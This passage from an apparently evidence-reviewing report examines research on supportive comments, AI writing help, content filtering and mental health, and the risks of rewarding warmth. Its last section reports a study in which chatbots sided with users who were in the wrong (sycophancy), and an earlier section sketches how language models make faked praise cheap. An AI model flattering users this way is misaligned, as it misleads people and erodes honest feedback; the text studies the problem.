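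He told Gizmodo that the affair was a misunderstanding and he should not have tried to discuss it on Twitter. Koko had explained the feature when people signed up, he said, and each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", as Gizmodo Australia reports. These disclosures partly answer the charge of secrecy. But a notice during sign-up is a weak basis for consent from someone who arrives in distress, and knowing that a bot exists is different from agreeing to help test it.

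The defence also makes the result harder to interpret. If every assisted message carried the note, the people who rated those messages highly had already had a chance to learn about the software. Perhaps many overlooked the note, or perhaps the novelty wore off. Morris gave no figures for how far the ratings fell, so Koko's experience is only anecdotal evidence of how readers react. However, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, cite several controlled studies with similar results. People judged AI replies more empathic than the average human reply when they did not know the source, but felt less heard once they learned it.

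### Newer studies of AI help

Readers may react badly to AI-assisted comments even if they aren't told that AI was involved. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

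All four tools led to longer comments and more dislikes. With every tool except the ready-made replies, people rated the answers to their own comments lower than the control group did. The ready-made replies also drew more "love" reactions. Depending on the tool, participants suspected 38% to 44% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in groups without AI. They often described the text as robotic or generic. AI-assisted comments also appeared to lower the quality of later comments in a thread, even those from people who had not used the tool.

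Another drawback of the ready-made replies was that people chose an agreeing one 49% of the time and a disagreeing one only 21%, with a stronger preference for agreement on politics than on pets. A site that offered such replies might get a warmer discussion but fewer comments like the one in which Ben doubted that the lane had caused the baker's losses. Software can also influence a commenter's opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines an assistant that completes sentences to favour one view on whether social media is good for society. It also cites earlier evidence that AI help makes people's language more predictable and writing less satisfying.

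In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people answered posts sceptical of vaccines. Those who had AI help rated their answers as more effective but less authentic than people who wrote alone rated theirs. Only those who used the AI without a guided process felt that their answers reflected their own thoughts less. A tool that first draws out what writers think may therefore preserve more of their voice. These were the writers' opinions of their own work, and vaccine sceptics may have judged the answers differently.

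One way around the problem is to teach people beforehand and leave the writing to them. Kumar and colleagues had 968 Americans each hold three short practice conversations with software that simulated someone facing a difficulty, such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totalling 90 seconds, some did both, and the rest did neither.

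Compared with people who had neither the coach nor the videos, those with the coach became better at inviting the other person to say more (by 0.59 SD), acknowledging feelings (0.47 SD) and showing that they had understood (0.46 SD). They also gave less unrequested advice (by 0.57 SD). The videos cost far less and reduced unrequested advice by almost as much, but they improved the other three skills by only about half as much or less. Participants' replies did not become more alike, which had been a risk.

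How empathic people considered themselves was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. So many unhelpful comments, such as "You just need to move on", may come from people who care. A short lesson in expressing empathy could improve their comments more than an appeal to feel it.

However, software simulated the person in trouble, and the main judge of the replies was also software. Independent human raters tended to prefer the conversations that the software judge had scored higher. It is unknown whether the lesson would improve a comment to a real stranger a month later.

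### How long the effects last and what friction costs

There is little evidence that prompts teach people anything lasting rather than just interrupting them. When Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again after almost three months, the greater openness to opponents had gone. On Twitter, people cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, and some may have grown used to the prompt. But prompted people also composed fewer offensive replies, and the number who wrote a fifth offensive reply was 13% lower than in the control group (the paper's discussion section gives 20%, which does not match its counts). Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the prompt's wording and design from time to time so that people keep noticing it.

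Every prompt also takes time and attention, including from people who meant no harm. Before the Twitter trial, outside raters judged that 5% of the replies that would trigger a prompt were not toxic. The prompted group wrote about 213,000 replies that triggered one, so up to 10,600 may have drawn an undeserved warning. The researchers did not ask how people felt about these warnings, but they note that someone answering an insult might see the prompt as an obstacle to self-defence. Prompts may also burden people who write in African-American English more, since software of this kind has tended to flag that dialect more often.

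The best measurement of this drawback comes from a Reddit trial of 97,616 people in 33 communities, reported in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024). The trial studied a feature that checks a post against a community's rules as it is being written. The feature can display a message or, going further than a nudge, block the post until the writer fixes it. In r/AskReddit, for instance, it can refuse a title that does not end with a question mark. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit.

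People with the feature started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer. But the number still up after three days rose by 5.8%, because AutoModerator, the software that applies each community's own rules, removed 35% fewer. The number that moderators removed themselves did not change significantly. The posts also drew 29% more comments. Some of the people who gave up may have had something worthwhile to contribute. Over the following four weeks, people with the feature were active on 1.4% fewer days, a change just short of statistical significance.

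Interrupting writers does not always drive them away. In the chats about gun laws, the suggestions interrupted writers whatever their tone, but about as many people completed a full-length conversation with the suggestions as without them. But a few interruptions in a paid study are easier to tolerate than one in every thread. In the study by Møller and colleagues, some people found that feedback on their drafts made them reflect more, and others found it exhausting. In the casual discussion about pets, participants submitted 42% of the drafts unchanged after asking for feedback. A site could reduce the burden by showing rules once to newcomers, interrupting only when its software rates a comment as very likely to be hostile, and offering help with wording only to people who ask.

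Most of this research studied open platforms, or imitations of them, where anyone can reply to anyone. The Prosocial Design Network points out that many conversations have since moved to group chats and closed communities, where methods that work on big platforms may be irrelevant or even backfire. For example, a reminder of how strangers usually behave may have little effect on a dozen friends who already know each other well.

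## Effects on users' mental health and well-being

Supportive comments could improve the mood of the people who receive, write or merely read them. Hiding hostile comments is a separate change with its own effects. Researchers have studied all four effects, but findings about one don't reliably apply to the others. For example, a friend's message may comfort a widower who feels nothing when he reads a kind comment to somebody else.

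Experiments in which people gave up Facebook are a useful comparison. In one, people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections gained 0.09 standard deviations in subjective well-being. In another, before the 2020 election, deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites both results. These are net effects, because someone who leaves Facebook loses birthday messages as well as arguments. In principle, a change that kept the messages and removed the arguments could do more good than leaving.

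### Comments from friends

The best-known study of received comments is *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well‐Being depends on Communication Type* (2016), by Moira Burke of Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. They surveyed 1,910 Facebook users in 91 countries once a month for three months and matched the answers to Facebook's counts of each person's activity in the month before each survey.

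According to Pacific Standard's *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook*, Burke and Kraut sorted Facebook activity into "composed" communication, which included comments and messages from a friend; "one-click" communication, which included likes; and "broadcast" communication, which included viewing friends' profiles. They also separated close friends from acquaintances.

People's well-being improved when close friends wrote to them more, but likes and passive reading made no difference. Receiving sixty comments from close friends in a month was associated with as large a gain in well-being as major life events such as getting married or having a baby, according to *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better*, a Carnegie Mellon announcement (Spice, 2016).

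*Online or offline* (Burke and Kraut, 2016), a summary of a companion paper, reports that people who received about 50 more comments a month than average from close friends scored only 1% to 3% better on life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. This gain was about as large as the loss from an illness, and a third to a half as large as the loss from a divorce or losing a job. These comparisons make the gain sound larger than it was, because major life events also changed the scores rather little from one month to the next. Fifty extra comments a month is nearly two a day, more than most people's close friends are likely to write because of a change in ranking.

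Spice lists depression among the measures that improved, but the companion paper found no change in depression, stress or negative mood. Comments from friends may therefore increase good feelings more reliably than they reduce bad ones.

Burke and Kraut followed the same people over time and adjusted for their well-being the month before, so they could rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that happy people always get more comments. They also asked about major life events, but smaller events, such as a birthday or a good holiday, can bring both more comments and a better mood. Only a randomized experiment could fully separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the event.

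The researchers counted comments without analysing the text, so the results cannot show whether a supportive comment does more good than a neutral one. This is the main limitation for a platform that wants to promote supportive comments. Burke suggested that the mere act of writing reminds the recipient of a relationship that matters. If so, a ranking that rewards warm wording would miss much of the benefit. A ranking that shows people more of their friends' posts might do better, because it would prompt more comments between friends.

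The benefit also depended on who wrote the comments. Extra comments from acquaintances were associated with gains of only 0.5% to 1.5%. In earlier research from the same Carnegie Mellon laboratory, talking to strangers online was associated with more depression. In a 2013 study, most people felt less stress when they talked with close friends, but people who had recently lost a job felt more.

### What newer research adds

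Later studies have mostly compared "active" use, such as posting and messaging, with "passive" use, such as scrolling. *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life* points out that this research largely stopped treating the comments and likes a person receives as a separate category. As a result, many newer studies bear only indirectly on what Burke and Kraut found.

Godard's *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation* (2025) pooled 141 studies with 145,394 participants and found that active and passive social media use had little connection with most of 13 measures of well-being. Most of the 897 correlations in the preprint version, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, were weaker than 0.10, the level at which one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

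However, both kinds of use were associated with more online social support. *Social Support at Your Fingertips*, which pooled 72 studies of students, similarly found a correlation of 0.12 between using social media and having social support. Passive use was also associated with worse emotional outcomes on social media in general, but not in social media groups. One possible reason is that group members read about a shared interest or problem, whereas people reading a general feed are more likely to compare their lives with others'.

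In the survey reported in *Online Social Support*, people with more support, whether online or in person, were less lonely, but only in-person support directly predicted life satisfaction. People with more of one kind of support also tended to have more of the other. Online support therefore seemed to add to the help people already had, which is discouraging if the aim is to reach those with no one else. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show which came first.

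In Godard's second study, 495 young adults were asked to complete 21 short surveys over seven days. When people felt more connected to others on social media, their mood was better, both at that moment and later. Active use tended to make people feel more connected, which in turn led to more active use. Passive use was associated with feeling less connected. All of these patterns varied considerably between people. The results suggest that a comment helps to the extent that it makes someone feel connected, which a score for compassionate wording measures only indirectly.

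### Hidden like counts

If likes do little for well-being, hiding like counts should not change it much either. In 2019, Instagram began a test meant to relieve the pressure to compete. It hid the like counts on other people's posts from some users, who could still see the counts on their own. An internal presentation from 2020, which *The Wall Street Journal* later obtained, reported no change in overall measures of well-being. In 2021 the company let everyone choose whether to see the counts, explaining that some people had found the change helpful and others annoying.

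Instagram did not publish the full results, so outsiders cannot tell how small an effect the test could have detected. The test also changed who could see a post's like total rather than how much approval anyone received, so it provides little evidence about how people feel when a post gets no response.

### Replies to people in distress

In a peer-support community, people with similar problems, usually strangers, answer one another's posts. What a reply says may matter more there than in ordinary conversation. In 2017, Munmun De Choudhury and Emre Kıcıman published a study of comments in Reddit's mental-health communities. They compared similar people who had received different kinds of replies and looked at who later showed signs of suicidal thinking. Lower risk was most clearly linked to esteem support, which affirms a person's worth or abilities, and network support, which reminds them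 that they belong to a group.

"You've got through worse than this" is esteem support, and "There are a lot of us here who know what this is like" is network support. A classifier for compassion might miss the first because it contains no explicit sympathy. The study has the usual weakness of matched comparisons. It also inferred risk from what people did on Reddit, and someone who stops posting has not necessarily recovered.

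Randomized trials of online peer support have had mixed results. In 2012, Kathleen Griffiths and colleagues published an Australian trial of 311 distressed adults, some of whom joined an online depression support group. After three months the group's members had improved no more than the control group, but at six and twelve months their depressive symptoms had fallen more than the control group's. An American trial of 300 people with serious mental illnesses, published in 2011, found no benefit from unmoderated online peer support over a year. Those who participated most in the online support were more distressed than the others, perhaps because people in a worse state had more reason to write.

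These trials tested access to a whole group, including its hostile, unhelpful and unanswered messages. They do not show what would happen if a platform moved the group's most supportive replies to the top. The studies of AI-coached replies do not fill this gap, because they measured how empathic the replies were and did not track whether distressed people recovered.

### Writing to other people

Someone who helps a stranger may feel useful or less alone, or may find it draining. There is little evidence on whether writing comments has these effects. Burke and Kraut found that people's well-being improved when they wrote more posts and comments to particular people, especially close friends. But people who write to their friends usually get replies, which could explain the benefit.

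An experiment in *Support from Social Media during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared people asked to use social media actively for ten minutes with people asked not to use it. The active group felt more connected and less isolated. The experiment took place during social distancing, when other company was scarce. Because it compared active use with no use, it cannot isolate the effect of writing.

Qiao and Ji (2026), in *The Differential Effects of Public and Private Active Social Media Use*, surveyed 689 Chinese adolescents and ran an experiment with 158 people based on imagined scenarios. In both, public activity such as posting to a whole network had a stronger effect on well-being than private messaging. This suggests that open comment threads may do more for the writer than private chats, but the experiment's imagined scenarios are a weak substitute for writing to real people.

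None of this research asked people to write supportive comments and compared them with people who wrote something else.

### Seeing other people's emotions

Most people who read a supportive comment are bystanders. In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the largest experiment on what these bystanders might feel. It tested emotional contagion, the idea that people pick up other people's moods, on 689,003 Facebook users over one week in January 2012. Facebook's software left out a share of the posts with positive words for some users and a share of the posts with negative words for others. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

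People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the gain in well-being from deactivating Facebook before the 2018 elections. The researchers argued that even an effect this small would add up across a network of Facebook's size.

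The experiment measured the words in users' posts, but users were never asked how they felt. Someone whose friends are sharing bad news may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact, without feeling any sadder. The software also classified posts by counting words from a list, so it would have counted "not happy" as positive.

The results counted against the worry that other people's good news makes readers miserable by comparison, but Burke and Kraut found that negative mood was about 1% higher among people who read more stories about acquaintances without talking to them. Reading about an acquaintance's promotion may feel quite different from reading a kind reply to someone in trouble, and neither study separated the two.

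The experiment became famous mainly because its subjects did not know about it. Facebook relied on their acceptance of its general data policy, which critics said was not informed consent to an attempt to change their mood. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying the practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The objection holds even though the effect was tiny, because nobody could be sure of that beforehand and some of the users were presumably already depressed.

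Later researchers recruited volunteers and asked them directly how they felt. Piccardi and colleagues found brief relief on X, but it came from demoting hostile content rather than adding kind content. Stray and colleagues tested five prosocial feeds and found no effect on well-being.

### A trial that hid toxic posts

Hiding hostile posts worsened users' mental health in a trial that Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues published in July 2026. The opposite would be expected if such posts make people angry and sad. Some of the same researchers had run the earlier experiment on toxic content and engagement. This time their extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, and they asked participants about symptoms of anxiety and depression.

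Participants were American adults who used social media on a computer. The advertisements promised a paid chance to improve their social media experience and did not explain what the extension did. One group joined during the 2024 election campaign and another between May and September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to have toxic content hidden and 40% to a control condition. Each of these groups had two versions:

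| Condition | What the extension hid |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33 |
| Toxicity and alienation | The same, plus content that scored above 0.7 for treating opponents as inferior or less than human |
| Random hiding | Posts and comments chosen without regard to toxicity |
| No hiding | Nothing |

The main analysis compared participants in the first two conditions with those in the last two. It covered 664 people who completed a survey at the start and another six weeks later. The extension worked as intended, with toxic content making up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the other groups saw.

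The next table shows how much worse the outcomes were for people whose toxic content was hidden. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published margins of error.

| Outcome after six weeks | Increase | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | 0.15 SD | 0.05 to 0.25 SD |
| GAD-7 anxiety score (0 to 21) | 0.7 points | 0.2 to 1.3 points |
| PHQ-8 depression score (0 to 24) | 0.9 points | 0.3 to 1.5 points |
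| Share of people above a moderate-symptom cut-off on either scale | 12 percentage points | 5 to 19 points |

Among anxiety symptoms, the largest increases were in fear that something awful might happen, nervousness, trouble relaxing and irritability. Among depression symptoms, they were in poor sleep, low mood and feeling like a failure. At twelve weeks, symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher, although fewer people answered and the estimate is less certain.

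The rise of 12 percentage points is the most alarming result and the one that depends most on a choice the researchers made. They multiplied PHQ-8 scores by 9/8 to imitate a nine-question version of the scale, so a 9 on the original counted as 10. With the usual cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-8, the increase is 9 percentage points. A small average change can cause a rise this large because many people start just below the cut-off, and someone who moves from 8 to 9 crosses the rescaled cut-off while feeling only slightly worse. The researchers had not registered this outcome in advance.

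People who had random content hidden had slightly fewer symptoms than people with nothing hidden, by 0.08 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with random hiding alone, hiding toxic content raised symptoms by 0.20 SD, so it is unlikely that people felt worse merely because their feeds had gaps or behaved oddly. The comparison is imperfect because the extension hid about 6% of content in the random condition and 8% in the toxicity conditions.

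### Why hiding hostility might make people lonelier

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed a source of company along with the hostility. Readers can still learn what a cousin cares about from the cousin's rude post about the council, and they can see from an argument that other people are around and paying attention. Without these posts, a feed may be more pleasant but feel emptier.

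The strongest evidence for this is a rise in loneliness of 0.34 SD, more than twice the rise in symptoms. Anger and the fear of missing out did not change measurably. People's beliefs about how common discrimination is and how generous others are did not change measurably either, so the filter did not seem to give them a more positive view of society. People also became less likely to think they had more good qualities than others, by 0.19 SD, although this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Seeing bad behaviour online may help some readers feel good about themselves by comparison.

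The harm was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers (ordinary people in their own circle, rather than public figures and organisations). The effect on symptoms grew by 0.11 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in the share of posts from peers. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties.

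The extension could not identify which authors were friends, so it counted an author as a peer if only one participant had seen that author's posts, the account had never been verified, and its posts typically received no more than 20 likes. An obscure hobby page could meet all three conditions. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to have more peers in their feeds, so the difference could come from something else about the people who do.

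Political allies may be another source of company. Symptoms rose by 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 SD among Republicans, but by only 0.03 SD among independents. Depending on the platform, 37% to 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured the reader's own side, 9% to 15% favoured the other side, and the rest were unclear. Hiding these posts may therefore have removed more support for the reader's side than for the other. This can explain only part of the effect, because only 9% of toxic posts on Facebook were about politics.

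The loneliness result needs caution. The researchers added the questions after seeing that symptoms had worsened in the first group, so only the second group, about 171 people, answered them at six weeks. They also mistakenly left out one of the standard scale's three questions, which asks about feeling isolated. When the first group answered the questions at twelve weeks, the difference was only 0.07 SD and not significant. Combining the two groups gives a difference of 0.21 SD, which is still significant but makes the loneliness result look less exceptional.

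### How far to trust the result

Several checks support the main finding. The preregistered analysis gives a slightly smaller but still significant rise in symptoms (0.12 SD). The results were similar during and outside the election campaign. People with filtered feeds were no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed, so few can have been reacting to the idea of being censored.

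However, the trial recruited 1,394 participants instead of the planned 2,578 or so, and only half of them completed the six-week survey. Dropout was about equal across the compared groups, so it probably did not create the effect. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the estimate had to be about 0.10 SD or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, the trial could have reached significance only by overestimating it.

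The comparison with deactivation is another reason to suspect an overestimate, because it would be surprising if hiding one item in twelve harmed users more than leaving Facebook altogether helped them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that deactivation combines several effects, and that the benefit of no longer comparing oneself with others could outweigh the loss of social contact. That is possible, but neither kind of experiment has measured the two effects separately.

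The trial's cut-off of 0.33 is low enough to catch comments that most readers would not call toxic, possibly including swearing between friends, blunt disagreement and jokes at a politician's expense. Nextdoor's filter used a higher cut-off of 0.70. The trial is therefore evidence against hiding all somewhat rude comments, but much weaker evidence about removing threats and hate speech.

On Reddit, hiding a toxic comment also hid all the replies beneath it, including harmless ones and any that defended the person under attack. On Facebook, the words "Deleted comment" replaced each hidden comment, which may have reminded readers that they were missing part of a conversation. Both things also happened in the random condition, so they cannot easily explain the whole effect, but losing replies to a heated comment may matter more than losing replies to a dull one.

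Differences between the trials may explain why this result seems to conflict with the trial of five feeds, in which even the feed that demoted hostile items left well-being unchanged. Users of that feed could still reach hostile posts by scrolling, and they spent only a few minutes a day on the three platforms in their browsers. Participants in the newer trial reported nearly two hours of social media a day, much of it on a computer, though Burke and Kraut found that people estimate such time poorly. The trials also used different questionnaires, and the WHO-5, used in the five-feed trial, could miss a modest rise in dread or self-criticism.

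The feed that only promoted constructive content did not improve well-being either, so there is little sign that promoting constructive posts made up for any harm from demoting hostile ones.

The newer trial only removed content, so it does not show whether adding supportive comments improves mental health or would relieve the loneliness that hiding toxic content seemed to cause. When the extension hid a post, the next one moved up whatever its tone. The trial also measured effects on readers, not on the people attacked in toxic posts, who have the most to gain from moderation.

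### Alternatives to hiding

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to evidence that removing hateful content reduces offline violence, and argue that platforms should change how they treat milder toxicity rather than stop moderating. A platform could cover a toxic post with a warning and let readers open it, or let them set their own thresholds. Readers would then still know who had posted.

They also suggest moderating posts from peers more lightly than posts from public figures and institutions, or letting people exempt their peers from the filter. The trial tested none of these ideas. Exempting peers is risky because a bully is often someone the victim knows, such as a classmate or former partner, so the exemption would leave some people exposed to the abuse that hurts them most. A platform would at least need to let readers withdraw the exemption from particular people.

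## Harms and abuses of promoting supportive comments

Promoting supportive comments can do harm even when the ranking software identifies kindness correctly. The comments may encourage someone to do something dangerous or reassure a person who is in the wrong, and some of them will be fake. Rewarding gentleness can also bury complaints made by people who have good reason to be angry.

### Encouragement in dangerous communities

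Suppose two women each get the reply "So proud of you, keep going, we're all behind you." One has just finished her first month of treatment for an eating disorder, and the other has announced that she doesn't need treatment. A classifier that reads only the reply will give it the same high compassion score both times.

Some online groups present anorexia as a way of life instead of an illness. In *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Lerman, Karnati and colleagues (2023) found 1.85 million tweets, posted by 83,883 accounts from October 2022 to March 2023, that contained terms linked to the promotion of eating disorders or self-harm. Their software detected joy in these tweets more often than any other emotion.

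*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared original posts with the replies to them. In Twitter groups that promoted anorexia, the posts expressed more sadness, fear and disgust than posts in other groups, while the replies expressed more joy and love. The same pattern appeared in a Twitter group that opposed these communities, and in Reddit forums about eating disorders and mental health. Warm replies are therefore weak evidence that a group helps its members recover.

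Toxicity scores could make the problem worse. People who criticised the pro-anorexia groups often swore at or insulted them, so the open classifier Detoxify often flagged the critics as toxic. A ranking that adds points for compassion and subtracts them for toxicity could easily place comments that encourage anorexia above comments that warn against it.

Lerman and her co-authors explain the appeal of these groups with a theory that other researchers developed to explain terrorism. According to the theory, people who feel they don't matter look for a way to matter, find a story that justifies extreme behaviour, and join a network that approves of it. The theory suggests that supportive comments play a similar role in extremist forums, though neither study examined one. Lerman and her co-authors acknowledge in the 2023 paper that the comparison could stigmatise people who are ill, and that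 similar processes also build social justice movements and support groups for marginalised people. Neither study shows that joining a pro-anorexia group makes anyone ill, and neither could identify which users had an eating disorder.

The obvious remedy is to reduce the bonus for compassion when a reply answers a post that promotes harm:

bonus = compassion score × (1 − h)

Here h is the estimated probability that the post promotes harm. With a compassion score of 0.9, the reply to the woman in treatment might keep a bonus of 0.86 (h = 0.05), while the reply to the other woman would get 0.09 (h = 0.9). But the formula would also demote "We care about you, please talk to someone who can help" under the second post, where such a reply is most needed. To avoid this, the software has to judge what the reply encourages by reading it together with the post. A language model can do this if its instructions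 include both texts, but the bridging attributes score each comment by itself.

Estimating h is feasible but error-prone. In the 2023 study, researchers trained software to distinguish harmful tweets from other tweets about diet and fitness, and it was 87% accurate even with the hashtags removed. However, half of the test tweets were harmful, and the researchers had labelled them by hashtag rather than by human judgement. If only 100 of 10,000 posts were harmful and the accuracy held for both kinds, the software would catch 87 harmful posts and wrongly flag 1,287 others. That is far too many false flags to justify deleting posts. It is more tolerable for withholding a bonus, because the replies under a wrongly flagged post would only lose their boost.

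Withholding a bonus also lets the conversation continue. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* cites research suggesting that strict moderation of posts about self-harm may silence helpful discussion and cut people off from support. However, Reddit banned forums that glorified eating disorders in 2018, and Lerman and colleagues found that the remaining discussion there was more focused on recovery than Twitter's and still emotionally supportive. Different people use the two sites, so the ban may not fully explain the difference, but support evidently continued after it.

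### Anger from people who describe mistreatment

Critics of ranking by tone can set out their objection in steps:

1. People who describe being mistreated are often angry, and often have good reason to be.
2. Software and other readers tend to mark down angry comments and accusations.
3. A ranking based on these judgements will place such accounts below calmer comments, including those of people who have never faced the problem or who caused it.
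4. People whose comments rank lower lose readers unless they hide their anger.
5. So a rule that treats every comment alike costs mistreated people more than others.

The second step has the most direct evidence. In a study of real posts on a neighbourhood network, five widely used moderation systems disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism. Human users did the same. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post flagged in this way thought worse of the community and their place in it. The study covered flagging posts for removal, but a ranking that uses the same kind of score would push the same posts down.

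According to BuzzFeed News, Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, said that Nextdoor suspended her for 48 hours after she called out neighbours whose comments about local protests she considered racist. Community leads had flagged her comment under a rule about keeping conversations "civil and respectful". The rule arguably applied, because her comment taunted the people it criticised, but a rule about tone doesn't cover politely worded racist remarks.

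Supporters of constructive ranking reply that they never meant to reward calmness alone. Tech and Social Cohesion states in its article on MySky that anger and strong disagreement can be constructive. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make destructive conflict constructive, without eliminating conflict or enforcing consensus. An angry person can still earn points for reasoning and for telling a personal story.

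Current scores only partly reflect this distinction. MySky and one of the feeds in the trial by Stray and colleagues both mark posts down for moral outrage, which ordinarily means anger at a wrong. Suppose two people comment on an article about letting agents. The first writes, "They told me the flat had gone, then offered my white colleague a viewing an hour later. It's a disgrace, and this whole town knows it goes on." The second writes, "Interesting piece. Do we know how common this is? I respect the agents who try to get it right." The table rates both comments on MySky's list of qualities, with equal weights and invented scores.

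| Quality | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Personal experience | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Curiosity | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Compassion | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Respect | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| *Average of the above* | *0.34* | *0.40* |
| Generalization | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Scapegoating | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Moral outrage | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| *Average of the four penalties* | *0.45* | *0.05* |
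| **Score** | **−0.11** | **0.35** |

The second comment scores much higher, although only the first contains information readers could not have guessed. If the operator dropped moral outrage from the list, the first comment would still score only 0.04, because the other penalties would remain. Dropping it might also have a drawback, because a constructive feed may need to demote hostility to reduce polarization.

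A more precise option is to separate rudeness from prejudice. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a paper on moderating memes, defines incivility as a rude or dismissive tone, or an opinion expressed with unusual intensity. It defines intolerance as behaviour that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, hateful speech, or stereotyping people to disqualify them. By these definitions, the comment about the flat is uncivil at worst, while "I'm sure they're lovely people, but families like that don't belong on our street" is civil but intolerant. A platform could penalise intolerance heavily and incivility lightly or not at all.

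Software could also look for first-hand accounts and exempt them from the outrage penalty. In *Understanding Self-Narration of Personally Experienced Racism on Reddit*, Yang and Counts (2018) built classifiers that were 83% accurate at recognising Reddit users' accounts of racism they had experienced, and up to 88% accurate at recognising four kinds of supportive reply. An exemption would let some merely abusive posts through, because people could present them as personal stories.

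In the study of the neighbourhood network, reframing the guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. Reframing is the only one of these remedies with experimental support, but it changed how people flag posts, not how software ranks them. Researchers could use data like those from the five-feed trial, which recorded 196 million items that participants saw, to check the effect on ranking.

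### Faked warmth

Ranking kind comments higher gives people who want attention a reason to imitate kindness. Stray and colleagues count it as a benefit that creators would adapt to a ranking that favors constructive content, but the easiest way to adapt may be to sound constructive without being constructive.

The gain from faking can be written as:

profit = extra views × value per view − cost of the fakes − chance of being caught × penalty

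Suppose a praise ring, a group of accounts that agree to compliment one another, adds 20 warm comments to a post. The ranking then gives the post 8,000 extra views, worth $4 in advertising. If people write the comments for 50 cents each, the ring loses $6. If a language model and a set of fake accounts supply them for 5 cents each, the ring makes $3. A one-in-four chance of a $20 penalty would turn that profit into an expected loss of $2. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why rewarding warmth is riskier when AI text is cheap. More kinds of fakery become profitable as the reward rises or the cost falls.

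Posts that bait kind replies are harder to deal with because the replies are sincere, and a classifier would correctly label them supportive. For example, someone posts an AI-generated picture of an old man beside a cake, with a caption saying nobody came to his birthday, and thousands of people wish him well.

The Prosocial Design Network describes the surreal AI-generated "Shrimp Jesus" images that spread on Facebook in 2023. They were obviously fake, but platforms had little reason to filter them out because they drew so much engagement. A ranking that counted only supportive replies would remove the incentive to make people angry, but not the incentive to spread fake images that draw engagement.

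How much people can gain by soliciting or faking supportive comments depends on how the ranking works. Facebook's 2018 system gave posts credit for the comments they received, so anyone who could attract comments gained reach. The bridging feeds in the trial by Stray and colleagues scored each item on its own words, so a birthday post would have gained no reach from the good wishes left in its comments. There is even less to gain on a site that uses warmth only to order comments within a thread, because a fake compliment can at best reach the top of one page.

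Another defence is to look at who approves. Facebook gave less credit for comments from strangers, but members of a ring can befriend each other. A system like Community Notes should resist a simple ring better, because it would attribute the members' approval of one another to a shared viewpoint. To get round this, the ring would have to build believable rating histories on both sides of a dispute, which takes time and money. MySky's plan to use approval from different groups might help in the same way, though it is meant to find common ground rather than catch cheats.

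None of the prosocial ranking trials described so far tested any of these defences. Nobody had much reason to cheat in them, so they provide little evidence of how well a warmth score would work after people had spent a year trying to exploit it.

Fake supportive comments also harm people who write sincere ones. Participants in the experiment by Møller and colleagues became more suspicious of one another when AI tools were available, and a kind comment means less to someone who thinks a machine may have written it.

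### Approval that misleads

Even sincere support can leave people worse off if it tells them they are right when they are wrong. The best evidence for this comes from research on AI chatbots, which often flatter their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's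 GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments in which people received a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict. Participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the endorsing reply changed the average rating, compared with the disapproving one.

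| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
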